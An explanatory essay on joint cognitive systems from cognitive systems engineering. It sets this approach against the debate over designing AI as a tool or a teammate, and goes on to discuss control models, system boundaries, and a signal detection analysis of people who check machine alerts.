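# Joint Cognitive Systems: A Third Position Between AI as Tool and AI as Teammate

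## What is the dispute between tool and teammate, and what would a third position have to do?

A joint cognitive system consists of people and machines that researchers treat as a single system, which pursues goals and keeps a process under control. The term comes from cognitive systems engineering (CSE), a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods began in the early 1980s to study and design systems of people and machines at work. Its practitioners try to improve joint performance, which is how well the people and machines do together rather than how well either does alone.

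In recent years some researchers have applied this idea to a dispute about artificial intelligence. People who hold the tool view think designers should build and describe AI as an instrument that people control and answer for. Supporters of the teammate view think a capable AI belongs on a team as a member, and that designers should build and study it using what psychologists know about teamwork. Supporters of the proposed third position, the joint view, say people should design and judge the whole joint cognitive system, whatever anyone calls the machine inside it.

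*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the dispute between tool and teammate to two texts from the early 1960s. Tong reads J. C. R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) as the origin of the teammate view and Douglas Engelbart's report "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) as the origin of the tool view. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer the way they think with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. Engelbart put the computer among the artifacts, languages, methods and training that together raise a person's ability to solve hard problems. But the two views are not so clearly separate, because most defenders of the tool view today could accept Licklider's division of labor, in which humans set the goals, chose the criteria and judged the results while computers did the routine work.

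Tong thinks the choice of word has practical consequences. Designers who believe they are building a tool will focus on human control and explanation, while those who believe they are building a partner may focus on autonomy, mutual adaptation and fluent conversation.

Researchers have not settled whether AI is a tool or a teammate. *AI as Teammate or Tool* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on AI for decision support, is still organized around that question. In a June 2025 talk, *Is the machine a partner or a tool*, the systems engineer Guy Boy called it a major issue in human-AI teaming and asked for a representation that covers humans and machines together. Others write as if the question were settled. The abstract of a conference panel, *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), opens with AI evolving "from tool to teammate", and Hoffa (2026),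 in *Teammate or tool*, names Asana and Microsoft as companies that already present their AI agents as teammates.

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like*, which appeared online in June 2025 and in print in June 2026. The abstract is about how to *view* an AI system, while the title is about what to *make* it. These questions are different, since someone could think a system is plainly a tool and still want to give it some habits of a good colleague. The word "more" in the title also allows for degrees, which a simple choice between "tool" and "teammate" does not.

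### Supertools and teammates

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known defender of the tool view. He puts automation and human control on two separate axes and argues that a good design can score high on both, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his laboratory, HCIL. Designers have long assumed instead that the more a machine does by itself, the less control its user has. A digital camera senses the light and steadies the image by itself, and the photographer still decides what the picture will be. If designers can have both, an autonomous partner offers them little. His objection to such partners is also partly moral. In Shneiderman (2021), *Human-Centered AI*, he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility or creativity. A person who previews an action, starts it and manages it while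 it runs can answer for what happens. So he wants people to talk about "supertools" instead, which include control centers and remotely operated robots, according to *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The case for teammates rests on coordination. In *Tools or Teammates*, McCarthy (2023) put the question to an online forum of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in July 2023, and two leading defenders of teaming replied. Nancy Cooke, of Arizona State University, defined a teammate as a member of a mixed, interdependent team whose members work toward a common goal in different roles. That definition doesn't require a teammate to be human, and Cooke suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. Mica Endsley, who had led a study of human-AI teaming for the US National Academies, gave three reasons why its members chose the framework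 of a team: such arrangements meet the definition; the idea of a team also covers adaptability, mutual support and backup; and the more capable a technology becomes, the more it needs to coordinate with people. The last reason seems the strongest. People don't have to coordinate with a hammer, but they do with a machine that works on one part of a job while they work on another, and team researchers have studied that kind of problem longest.

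The dispute between these positions is partly verbal. In the review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) reports a complaint that defenders of the tool view conflate machines as teammates *of humans*, which cooperate with people on shared problems, with machines as *human teammates*, which are as capable as people. Cooke claims only the first, and Shneiderman mostly criticizes the second. Cooke also says explicitly that a machine teammate need not be in control. Wei Xu, who has worked with Shneiderman, added in the forum thread that a team has different roles and that an AI need not lead.

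But the two positions do disagree about initiative. McCarthy reports a working rule from an exchange between Shneiderman and Endsley, "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution", under which the person starts each action. Teammates who back one another up sometimes act before anyone asks, and a designer can't fully allow this while following the rule. Shneiderman opens his essay by describing his public debates on this question with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in early 1997. Maes wanted a software agent that "can take initiative because it knows what your interests are", while Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control what their software did.

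### McCarthy's three groups

McCarthy's 2024 review sorts researchers into three groups. The first treats AI systems as highly capable tools, in a tradition that goes back to function allocation, the practice of deciding in advance which tasks go to people and which to machines. McCarthy notes that this is not the majority view, citing Shneiderman, who holds it. The second group treats the systems as teammates. Some of its members take human teams as their model, while others prefer teams of humans and animals, such as a handler with a search-and-rescue dog. The third group finds both metaphors limiting and talks about "joint activity", work in which two or more agents depend on one another and must coordinate to finish it. McCarthy calls this third view "emerging", though he also traces it to a 1985 paper by Woods.

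Tool and teammate are both answers to the question of what the machine is like, while the joint view answers the question of what to measure. McCarthy describes the joint approach as a collection of methods and theories more than a design metaphor, with the whole team as the unit of analysis and the team's performance as the variable that matters. A person could therefore accept the joint view and one of the other two. McCarthy does so himself, since he adopts the joint researchers' measures and then favors the teammate metaphor within them. If many people can do this, the joint view may turn out to be less a third position than a shared framework within which the other two sides continue their argument.

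Michael Rayo, a cognitive systems engineer at Ohio State University, told the forum that the labels "tool" and "teammate" both mislead and that joint human-machine activity had proved the most reliable guide for his own designs. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University also thought the labels unhelpful, but for a different reason. He said the important thing is for people to have an accurate mental model of what an agent can do for them and to them, which they can be given without deciding what sort of thing the agent is.

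*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, a conference paper, proposes another alternative, the "sidekick", a helper from popular fiction that both does work and helps others do it. The paper reports that this metaphor produced new design ideas in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defense. The metaphor may well be fruitful, but it leaves designers choosing among three metaphors instead of two. The joint view is of interest because its supporters say designers no longer need to make that choice.

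### The charges

A familiar objection to the teammate view is that machines are not good enough to be teammates. McCarthy cites Groom and Nass, who argued in 2007 that machines lacked robust mental models and had too little self-knowledge, and Endsley conceded in the forum that very little AI acted like a teammate. But Endsley was describing the systems of July 2023, and many of the researchers McCarthy cites reply that the limit is not inherent to machines. Better machines would answer this objection, but five others would remain, and those are the ones that matter for a third position.

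Rayo's objection to the tool view is the most serious. He says that calling a system a tool masks its effect on the thinking of the people who use it. He draws his line much lower than McCarthy, who drew his between automation and autonomy. For Rayo, any machine that takes in data and presents an output belongs to a different class of technologies, because the output can change how a person frames a problem, what the person detects, and how much coordination the work requires. Advait Sarkar, whom McCarthy quotes on the other side, is right that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration", but a hammer doesn't suggest where the nail should go. Samu and colleagues describe one effect of the kind Rayo has in mind, a "fluency trap" in which people come to trust a system more without making better decisions. Shneiderman could reply that maps and gauges shape thought too, and that a careful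 designer of tools allows for it. So Rayo's objection is best taken as a claim that the word "tool" makes it easy to forget this effect, though it doesn't force anyone to.

Critics also say that the tool camp's examples are too simple. McCarthy lists the usual ones: digital cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots. The teammate metaphor is meant for complex work that demands a lot of thought and involves several parallel activities. The criticism shows that defenders of the tool view have mostly illustrated it where high automation and high control are easiest to combine, but it doesn't show that the view is false. A photographer has time to preview a shot, while someone overseeing several machines at once may not have time for a similar check.

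Shneiderman's first objection to the teammate view is that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. Cooke's "another species" is a direct answer, and so are the human-dog teams, which work well without the dog being more like a human. Still, the teammate view tends to encourage imitation. Groom and Nass required a teammate to share mental models, put the group's needs before its own and take part in mutual trust, which is a fair description of a good human colleague. Even McCarthy, who recommends the animal research, finds it natural to assume that machines will need the same kinds of "team skills" as people.

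The requirement of a shared goal is also a weak point. Cooke's definition of a team includes a common goal, but Christopher Miller, another contributor to the forum, pointed out that a lever seems to qualify, since it is separate from its user, shares a goal with them, and plays a different role. If "common goal" is loose enough to cover a lever, we learn little by applying it to AI. If it means that the machine wants what its colleagues want, someone should check that it does before calling it a teammate. Cooke and her co-authors seem aware of the difficulty, since McCarthy's list of open research questions in their 2023 article includes whether teams need a shared goal at all.

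The last charge against the teammate view is that it blurs responsibility. Miller, making a point about psychology, says that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame the machine when a computer or robot does something harmful to the team's work. He thinks researchers should at least allow talk of machines as teammates because users already treat them that way. Shneiderman could find the same observation alarming, because people who blame the machine may never hold responsible the person who could have prevented the harm.

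### Dissolving the dispute or inheriting it

A third position could dissolve the dispute if design decisions no longer depend on whether AI is called a tool or a teammate. If the same objections still apply despite the new terms, it inherits the problems instead.

Suppose a hospital is buying software that watches patients' records for early signs of infection, and its designers must decide whether the software may page a doctor by itself or must leave that to the nurse. A strict defender of the tool view will want the nurse to start the action. A defender of teaming may want the software to page the doctor as backup when the nurse is busy. On the joint view, the designers would try both arrangements on hard cases and compare how well nurses, doctors and software together catch infections. If the comparison settles the question, the designers don't need to decide whether the software is a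 tool or a teammate, and the dispute has dissolved, at least for that decision. But suppose letting the software page doctors catches more infections and also wakes more doctors for nothing. Somebody must then decide how to weigh the extra infections caught against the false alarms, and who is responsible for a night when the software paged nobody. If the joint view offers no answer, or if its answer turns out to be Shneiderman's or Cooke's in other terms, it has inherited the problem. Advice to design the whole system well would not dissolve the dispute, because neither camp would reject it.

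Users on the ward will supply their own labels even if designers stop needing them. In an experiment by Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026), people whose aid had the role of "tool" rated their own accuracy higher than people whose aid had the role of "teammate" did. This suggests that the word can alter a person's judgment of their own work. *What's in a Name* (2026), a study of how such roles affect people's acceptance of AI, starts from the observation that use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence. The effect of labels need not count against the joint view. Its supporters can treat the label as one more design feature, like the color of an alarm, and pick whichever word leads to better joint performance, instead of basing the design on the label.

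Each of the five charges has a form in which it could return:

1. The effect on human thinking returns if researchers score only the result of the joint work and miss that the people in it have stopped noticing things for themselves.
2. The complaint about simple examples returns if the evidence for the joint view comes from tasks as tame as taking a photograph.
3. Imitation returns if the requirements for joint activity are human team skills under another name. Rayo takes his basic requirements, among them common ground and machines that people can observe, predict and direct, from a paper about "team players", so the suspicion is not idle.
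4. Shared goals return if people speak of a system that "pursues goals" and leave out who chose them.
5. Blurred responsibility returns if the whole system is what succeeds or fails, since a hospital can discipline a nurse or sue a supplier but can do neither to a joint cognitive system.

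## What is a joint cognitive system?

In the 1970s engineers usually modeled a control room in two parts, the plant with its automation and the operator, and connected them with an interface of dials, alarms and switches. Their model of the operator followed the information processing view, which treated a person much like a computer of the period that took in information, processed it in steps and produced a response. This gave designers the manageable job of presenting information in a form that operators could take in and respond to correctly.

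CSE began as a reaction against that picture. In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) call the older tradition "dualistic" and say, accurately, that CSE focused on control rather than cognition, despite its name. In *Cognitive systems*, a long review of Hollnagel and Woods's two books, Bade (2008) reports that the pair gave three reasons for the change: workplaces that combined people and technology had become more complex, clumsy use of new technology was causing failures, and linear models of the mind had reached their limits. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, gives the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of these failures.

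Hollnagel had been criticizing the information processing view since the 1970s. One of his objections was that it describes people as responding to whatever a display presents. An operator who hears a dozen alarms has to decide which to investigate, and may look for a reading that none of the alarms reported. If people search for and select information, a designer can't treat the display as the input and the operator as the processor.

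In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of the 1983 paper that set out their approach, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) reject the idea that one can understand a "man-machine system" by taking it apart like a mechanism. But they still treat operator and machine as two sides to be matched, which makes the paper less radical than what followed. Operators have a mental model of the machine, and designers build an image of the operator into it. Hollnagel and Woods ask designers to make that image fit the people who will use the machine.

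In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a "third type of cognitive system", a single system made up of people and artificial systems. Most of the article criticizes a hypothetical computer consultant that gives its user ready-made solutions. He argued that anyone who applies a computer to decision-making is designing a joint system, whether or not they realize it. How well that system performs depends heavily on how the designer arranges its parts. Woods also held that the joint system should perform better than either the person or the machine could alone.

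The two books came twenty years later. Hollnagel was the main author of the volume of theory (2005), and Woods of the volume of cases (2006). By then the field's name had become confusing. Flach (2017), in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, quotes a blog post in which Hollnagel says the name can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, which is what he and Woods meant. Flach complains that many practitioners still follow the first meaning. They divide the system into components and apply their methods to the human ones, which restores the picture that the founders wanted to get rid of.

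### What "cognitive" means

Hollnagel and Woods changed their definition of a cognitive system over the years, and the change matters for AI. Under their 1983 definition, which Flach quotes, a cognitive system produces "intelligent action", and its behavior is goal oriented, "based on symbol manipulation", and guided by knowledge of the world. The mention of symbol manipulation is surprising, since it belongs to the information processing view that Hollnagel was attacking. Hollnagel and Woods thought that people obviously met the definition, that machines did so "potentially if not actually", and that a human-machine system as a whole "definitely" did.

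In 1985, Woods defined a cognitive system much as one might describe a mind. The system is goal directed and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan, monitor and change its actions. It works from both incoming data and concepts it already has.

By 2005 little of that remained. Bade quotes the new definition from page 22 of the book, which says that a cognitive system can modify its behavior on the basis of experience "so as to achieve specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder. Without outside help, things tend toward more of it, as when coffee cools to room temperature. An anti-entropic end is a particular order that a system maintains against this tendency, using energy from elsewhere. Examples are the steady temperature of a reactor and a car's position in its lane on a windy day. Baxter defines a cognitive system more simply as one that can control what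 it does. Most living organisms meet this definition, as do some machines and all organizations that can steer themselves.

*What Is a Cognitive System?* (Lintern, 2007) gives an example that shows how much the 1985 and 2005 definitions differ. Army ants rotate the direction of their raids by about 22.5 degrees each day, cover the full circle around their camp in 16 raids, and then move to a new site. Each ant lays a scent trail and responds to the trails it meets, and none has a plan for the whole pattern. It would be a stretch to say that the colony has knowledge about itself, as the 1985 definition requires. But the colony keeps itself fed, and earlier raids affect later ones, so it seems to meet the 2005 definition.

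The 1985 definition requires evidence that a system knows things about itself and plans with that knowledge. The 2005 definition is based on control, which an observer can check from outside by watching whether the system maintains a particular order despite disturbances and whether its behavior changes with experience. A designer can therefore include a language model in a joint cognitive system without first deciding whether it understands anything.

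According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods answer the concern that "ends" implies a mind by saying that cognitive systems *appear* to have a purpose and that it is practical to describe them this way. They add that a joint system's purpose is often the same as that of the people in it, though an organization may have purposes of its own. Flach goes much further, calling the whole "an adapting organism with a life of its own", which the 2005 definition does not require.

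The definition leaves unclear how simple a cognitive system can be. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, quotes another wording from page 78 of the same book, "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior", which leaves out experience. An ordinary thermostat keeps a house warm but does not learn, so it would be a cognitive system under the page 78 definition but probably not under the one on page 22. Not everyone who uses the term accepts that machines can qualify. Lintern defines a cognitive system by the work of knowing, understanding, planning and judging, and insists that devices, unlike people, do not reason.

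A cognitive system becomes joint when it works with something else, which can be another cognitive system, a physical object or a rule. According to Sanderson, Hollnagel and Woods count rules as social artifacts. A person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, as Baxter points out, while two people, or a person with an artifact, form a joint system. A carpenter with a hammer is therefore a joint cognitive system, so applying the term to a person working with an AI doesn't establish whether the AI is more than a tool.

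In practice researchers study harder cases than hammers. Baxter lists three features, at least one of which such cases have:

1. Getting a response from the system takes more than a simple action, so the user may have to plan.
2. The artifact is partly unpredictable, because its design is ambiguous or its user lacks training.
3. The artifact involves a process that runs at its own pace, so that time is scarce.

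A hammer has none of these features, and a car in traffic can easily have all three.

### Co-agency

Hollnagel and Woods say that co-agency, rather than interaction, distinguishes a joint cognitive system. Co-agency means that a person and a machine act together on something else, while interaction is the exchange between them, such as when the person presses a button or the machine gives a warning.

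Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. A designer concerned with interaction will ask whether the driver can find the switch, read the display and hear the warning, while one concerned with co-agency will ask whether the driver and the cruise control together keep a safe gap when a motorcycle cuts in during heavy rain. A car could pass every test of its interface and still fail to keep that gap if the driver reads the display correctly, sees that the cruise control is on, and waits for it to brake for a motorcycle that its sensor has missed.

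The second designer has included the road, which a diagram of person, interface and machine leaves out. Woods's scheme has three elements: agents, artifacts and the external world with its demands. Sanderson explains that researchers who use this scheme must study the elements together instead of studying each alone and adding up the results. They have to watch qualified people meet the real demands of their work with the kind of tools they actually use, which makes the research slow and expensive.

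Lundberg and Johansson accept that the performance of a joint system makes sense only at the level of the whole, but they also want analysts to find its "joints", the points in time where person and machine connect. They look for when an operator can perceive what is happening, when the operator can decide, and when an action can still affect the process. In the case of the motorcycle, an analyst would ask whether the driver could see it early enough for braking to help. This seems a sensible correction to the more holistic statements in the field, since nobody can study a whole without looking at particular places in it.

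Co-agency is also a weaker idea than teamwork, because two agents can act on the same thing without sharing an aim. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau note in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (2003) that drivers have to cooperate with their cars' automated systems and sometimes compete with them. If a driver swerves around a pothole while the lane-keeping system steers back toward it, the two are co-agents in the theory's sense but not a team.

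### A driver, a car and a road

Analysts of a joint system have to decide where it ends. According to Baxter, the boundary depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis. The emphasis on control suggests that the system includes the things that affect its purpose and that it can control. Things that affect its purpose but that it can't control belong to the environment, and the system has to cope with them.

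Hollnagel and colleagues, in a project at the carmaker Saab, treated the driver and the car as one system. They say this system is in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if it can avoid the unwanted outcomes of such conditions. Read literally, the first part of this definition would include a car whose driver is asleep on an empty, straight road. Their explanation of the definition is better because it requires the system to be *able* to prevent unexpected conditions.

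In one model, driving consists of four control loops that run at the same time. Tracking holds the car's speed and lane position through corrections that take less than a second and need no attention. Regulating sets the target speed and the position among other cars, over a second to a minute. Monitoring follows the state of the car, the traffic and the signs, for up to the whole trip. Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, mostly before it starts. By 2003, cars had automated much of the tracking, some of the regulating and little of the rest.

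The loops explain how a disturbance in one affects the others. A new arrival time changes the target, which changes the plan, which may lead to riskier overtaking. In the other direction, a safety system that intervenes during tracking can disrupt the maneuver the driver was regulating.

Suppose the purpose is to get one person safely to a ferry port on a winter evening. The driver and car can control speed, lane position, the gap to the next car and the choice of route. They can only anticipate or recover from things outside their control, such as ice on a bend, a badly timed traffic light or the driver behind.

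If the analyst widens the boundary to include the road and the authority that maintains it, the system can also control the speed limits, the signs, the timing of the lights and even the ice, since a crew can salt the bend in the afternoon. This control is much slower, because a driver corrects the steering in a fraction of a second, while the authority needs hours to salt a road and years to straighten one. The purpose also changes, from one person's trip to safe passage for everybody who uses the road.

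The analyst can widen the boundary again to include the other drivers and a control center that watches the traffic, which makes the flow of cars controllable. Operators can lower the speed limit ahead of a jam or hold cars at an entry ramp, and drivers can open gaps for one another. But holding cars at the ramp may make this driver miss the ferry, even though the traffic system is working well for its own purpose. The weather stays outside all three boundaries because it affects each system's purpose but none of the systems can control it.

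### Four modes of control

A driver's control can go from good to poor within an hour. Hollnagel's contextual control model describes such changes without listing the steps in a person's thinking. *Modelagem da acao humana*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides based on Hollnagel's 2000 account, summarizes the model's four modes, which differ in how a person picks the next action. In the strategic mode, people look far ahead and keep their main goals in view. In the tactical mode, they more or less follow a known procedure. In the opportunistic mode, they act on whatever stands out at the moment, and in the scrambled mode, the choice is close to random. The mode depends on context, including how many goals people are pursuing and how much time they seem to have.

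The trip to the ferry could pass through all four control modes. Control is strategic before leaving, when the driver checks the forecast, picks the coast road because crews salt it first, and allows an extra hour. It is tactical on the road, where the driver keeps to the limit and follows the signs for a diversion. Control becomes opportunistic when the diversion jams. With the extra hour nearly gone, the driver changes lanes whenever another lane moves, and follows a van down a side road because its driver seems to know the way. There the car slides on ice and control becomes scrambled, as the driver brakes, steers, lets go and brakes again in no useful order. The car's stability control straightens the car by braking single wheels. The driver then pulls into the first gap in the hedge (opportunistic), switches on the hazard lights and checks the tires as the handbook advises (tactical),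 and gives up on the evening ferry and books one for the morning (strategic).

The driver in this story moves up and down the scale one mode at a time, as Hollnagel expected. Stanton and colleagues tested this in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* by placing teams in a simulated energy distribution system. They could reliably sort the teams' behavior into the four modes, and the teams moved between modes in the order Hollnagel had proposed. This is decent evidence that observers can recognize the modes, but it is harder to believe that people always go through them in order. A skid on the main road could have taken the driver from routine driving to panic in about a second, and any opportunistic phase in between would be very hard to observe.

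The skid also leaves it unclear whose mode the model describes. The driver was in the scrambled mode while the stability control carried on with its procedure. By Hollnagel and colleagues' definition, the joint system stayed in control because it avoided the unwanted outcome, even though the driver had lost control completely. The opposite can happen when a calm driver with an excellent plan is in a car whose automation is steering toward a barrier. An analyst who reports only one mode for the whole system will miss both cases.

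### Does it matter who draws the boundary?

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins reached a similar unit of analysis by another route. He studied the navigation team on a US Navy ship, which had to plot the ship's position every few minutes when near land. As Blomberg describes it in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* (2009), two people take the bearings of landmarks through telescopic sights and report them by telephone, a third logs them, and a fourth draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. Each person's step is trivial, but together the steps compute where the ship is. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition. He credits the team and its instruments with memory, perception and even confirmation bias, and mostly means this literally. Like Hollnagel and Woods, he thinks researchers should study people and artifacts together. But he keeps the idea that cognition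 is computation and extends it beyond the head, while they replaced it with control. Lintern also observes that the instruments in Hutchins's account are tools under human direction, whereas Hollnagel and Woods allow that a machine may be a "team player". To Lintern, this suggests that the machine has intentions on a par with a person's.

Hutchins also offers a different boundary, where the density of interaction drops steeply. It seems a researcher could measure this without asking about anyone's purpose. But under Baxter's rule, a car engineer and a road authority will draw different systems around the same driver, so a critic could say that a joint cognitive system is only a choice made by whoever describes it.

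Hutchins's rule does not resolve the difficulty, because in his own analysis the system around a single bearing taker changes from moment to moment with the task. Density is also a poor guide to importance. A driver may adjust the radio throughout the trip and never meet the crew that salted the bend, yet the crew matters far more to a safe arrival. Blomberg cites Mark Perry, who regards the boundaries in distributed cognition as "artificially defined" and the theory as a tool for analysis. Researchers can also redraw boundaries inside a system. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties* (Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues, 2019), a joint systems study of an aircraft cockpit, abandons the usual boundary between an agent and the medium through which information passes.

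A boundary that depends on purpose need not be arbitrary. Once analysts agree on a purpose, the facts limit where they can draw the boundary. Ice affects a safe arrival whatever the analysts think, and so does whether salt melts it in time. If two analysts with the same purpose disagree about what belongs in the system, one of them can be wrong. Baxter's rule also lets the boundary depend on the focus of the analysis, which is more troubling because it could excuse a study that leaves out the road authority because its staff wouldn't give interviews.

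A designer who wants to understand a system can reasonably let the purpose of the analysis set the system's boundary. This becomes a fault when people compare designs or assign blame without saying which boundary they used. For example, the hospital software that watches for infections may page a doctor by itself. If the analyst draws the system around the software, the nurses and tonight's patients, a false alarm does almost no harm. If the system also includes the doctors and the patients they will treat tomorrow, every false alarm does some harm. The same software could therefore win the comparison under the narrow boundary and lose it under the wide one. Designers can guard against this by fixing the purpose and the boundary before they run the test, and by also reporting the result for at least one wider system.

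This precaution works only if people agree on the purpose. Hollnagel and Woods remark that a joint system usually has the purpose of its human part, which is enough for one driver in one car. But a traffic system contains thousands of people with different destinations, and the boundary rule gives an analyst no way to choose among their purposes.

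## Why can a better machine make the whole system worse?

A more accurate machine can make a joint system perform worse, even when everyone agrees on what the system is for. Woods explained part of the reason in 1985, using a hypothetical computer consultant like the "machine experts" of the time, which were programs meant to match a specialist in a field such as medicine.

The user starts a session with the consultant program. The program selects the data to collect and prompts the user for them. It then gives a solution, perhaps a list of diagnoses with a likelihood beside each. The user can sometimes request an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer already given. The user then accepts the answer or overrides it.

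Nobody designed the user's job. The designers judged the program by how often it was right, and they left to the user whatever they hadn't automated, such as examining patients and giving injections. The user ends up gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers. Woods says that interface design then becomes a matter of using the human as "an interface between the machine and its environment".

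The machine controls the exchange because it asks the questions. A doctor who notices something odd that the program didn't ask about can't enter it. Woods cites one proposal to let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them, in the hope that they would accept its answers more readily. Woods thought reluctant users were very often a symptom of a badly designed joint system, while the designers he criticizes treated acceptance as a problem with users, separate from the quality of the program.

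Filtering the machine's answers is also hard. The user has to decide what the machine's answer is, since the likeliest diagnosis may be less urgent than an unlikely but fatal one. The likelihoods can also mislead, because many programs displayed numbers that were good only for ranking as if the differences between them were meaningful. The user can only accept or reject the answer, which creates a conflict between responsibility and authority. And the skill needed to spot a bad answer comes from doing the work that the machine has taken over. Woods quotes a description of a program that lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so he or she has to rethink the whole layout.

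Human advisers can cause the same trouble. Woods describes studies by Alty and Coombs of people who advised computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem that was close to the user's but not the same. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods wanted machines to give this second kind of help, for instance by criticizing the user's plan.

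### Redundant and diverse arrangements

A user can filter the consultant's answers by solving the problem independently and comparing results. Woods calls the resulting system redundant rather than diverse, by analogy with equipment reliability. A plant with two identical electric pumps is redundant, since one can take over when the other wears out, but both stop in a power cut. If one of them runs on diesel, the plant is also diverse. The consultant and its user are like the two electric pumps because both diagnose the problem from the same data, so whatever misleads one may mislead the other. In a diverse system each would contribute something different, as when a program stores every drug interaction and the doctor has seen how the patient walks.

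Suppose the doctor and the program each get 10% of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases, but if they fail on the same cases, both are wrong in 10%, and comparing their answers never reveals the errors. Even with unrelated errors, they disagree in 18% of cases, and somebody must then find out which is right. The program also saves no work, because the doctor still diagnoses every case.

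Woods thought redundancy could suit a workplace where people were inconsistent or forgetful, but he complained that designers adopted it without asking what was going wrong. For example, if operators tend to cling to their first diagnosis, a machine that offers its own diagnosis may narrow their search even further.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, makes a similar objection to human review of general-purpose AI. It argues that a reviewer can find an error in the machine's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or deriving it independently, and deriving it takes the time that the machine was supposed to save. This is true of some tasks. An officer can't tell what a summary of a case file has left out without reading the file. But the objection is too strong as a general claim, because many answers take less work to check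 than to produce. The same officer can check a quotation from a witness by opening the transcript, particularly if the machine gives the page. Designers can therefore avoid some of the duplicated work by choosing tasks whose answers are easy to check, or by making the machine show where its answers come from.

### Two decision makers in series

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modeled part of this argument mathematically. They had in mind factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor watches a process and raises an alert. A person then looks at the data, confirms or rejects the alert, and acts. The machine and the person are two decision makers in series, with partly overlapping information.

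The model uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s to describe decisions based on noisy evidence. For example, the hospital software that watches for infections might give every patient a score. Infected patients score higher on average than uninfected ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The basic version of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. The software's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the scores don't help distinguish the groups, and the overlap shrinks as d′ grows.

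The response criterion is the score above which the software raises an alert. Lowering it catches more infections and causes more false alarms, while d′ stays the same. The two error rates are enough to recover d′, as Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, explain:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector that flags 84% of infected patients and 16% of uninfected patients has a d′ of about 2.

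The person also has a sensitivity and a criterion. For someone filtering a machine's answers, Woods defines sensitivity as the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the criterion as how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting one. An ideal person uses two criteria, requiring less evidence after an alert than when the machine is silent. How far apart the two criteria should be depends on how good the machine is. Meyer and Kuchar credit a 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin with the point that the best settings for person and machine have to be worked out together.

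According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually set the monitor's criterion to give the monitor itself the best balance of hits and false alarms, but this setting is not best for the whole system. The best setting depends on how the operator monitors the process and how much other work the operator has. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload.

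In Woods's summary of these models, the joint system can do much better or much worse than the machine alone. Even when a detector is sensitive, its alerts quickly lose their value as evidence if it leans too far toward raising or withholding them. He therefore thought people should weigh the machine's output as evidence rather than treat it as a decision to accept or reject. Meyer and Kuchar's figures show how much performance is lost when the machine reports only a decision. If a person and a machine each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, the best they can achieve together is about 1.41 when the person can use the machine's full score, and about 1.3 when the machine gives only an alert or silence.

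### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and does not come from Sorkin and Woods. A hospital has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are emergencies. One person checks the alerts, has time for 100 of them, and judges each one correctly. The hospital can buy detector A or detector B.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Other cases flagged | 180 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
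| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.49 | about 2.41 |
| Total alerts | 275 | 97 |
| Emergencies caught after checking | about 35 | 70 |

Detector A is more sensitive than Detector B and misses far fewer emergencies. But it raises 275 alerts, of which only 95 are real, and the person can't tell in advance which ones those are. They check 100 at random and find about 35 emergencies. Detector B raises 97 alerts, so the person checks them all and the hospital catches 70 emergencies, twice as many as with Detector A.

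Raising A's hit rate, the obvious improvement, hardly helps. If it rose to 99% with the same false alarms, A's d′ would be about 3.17, but the person would find less than one additional emergency. The person's time is the limiting factor, and A's false alarms take up most of it.

The problem is easy to fix by showing the person A's scores. If they checked the 100 highest, they would find about 73 emergencies, compared with about 71 if they did the same with B (assuming the bell curves of the basic theory). The more sensitive detector does better when its alerts are ranked, so the example is not evidence that higher sensitivity is harmful. Choosing between two detectors requires knowing how many alerts someone can check and in what order, as well as the detectors' sensitivity or hit rates.

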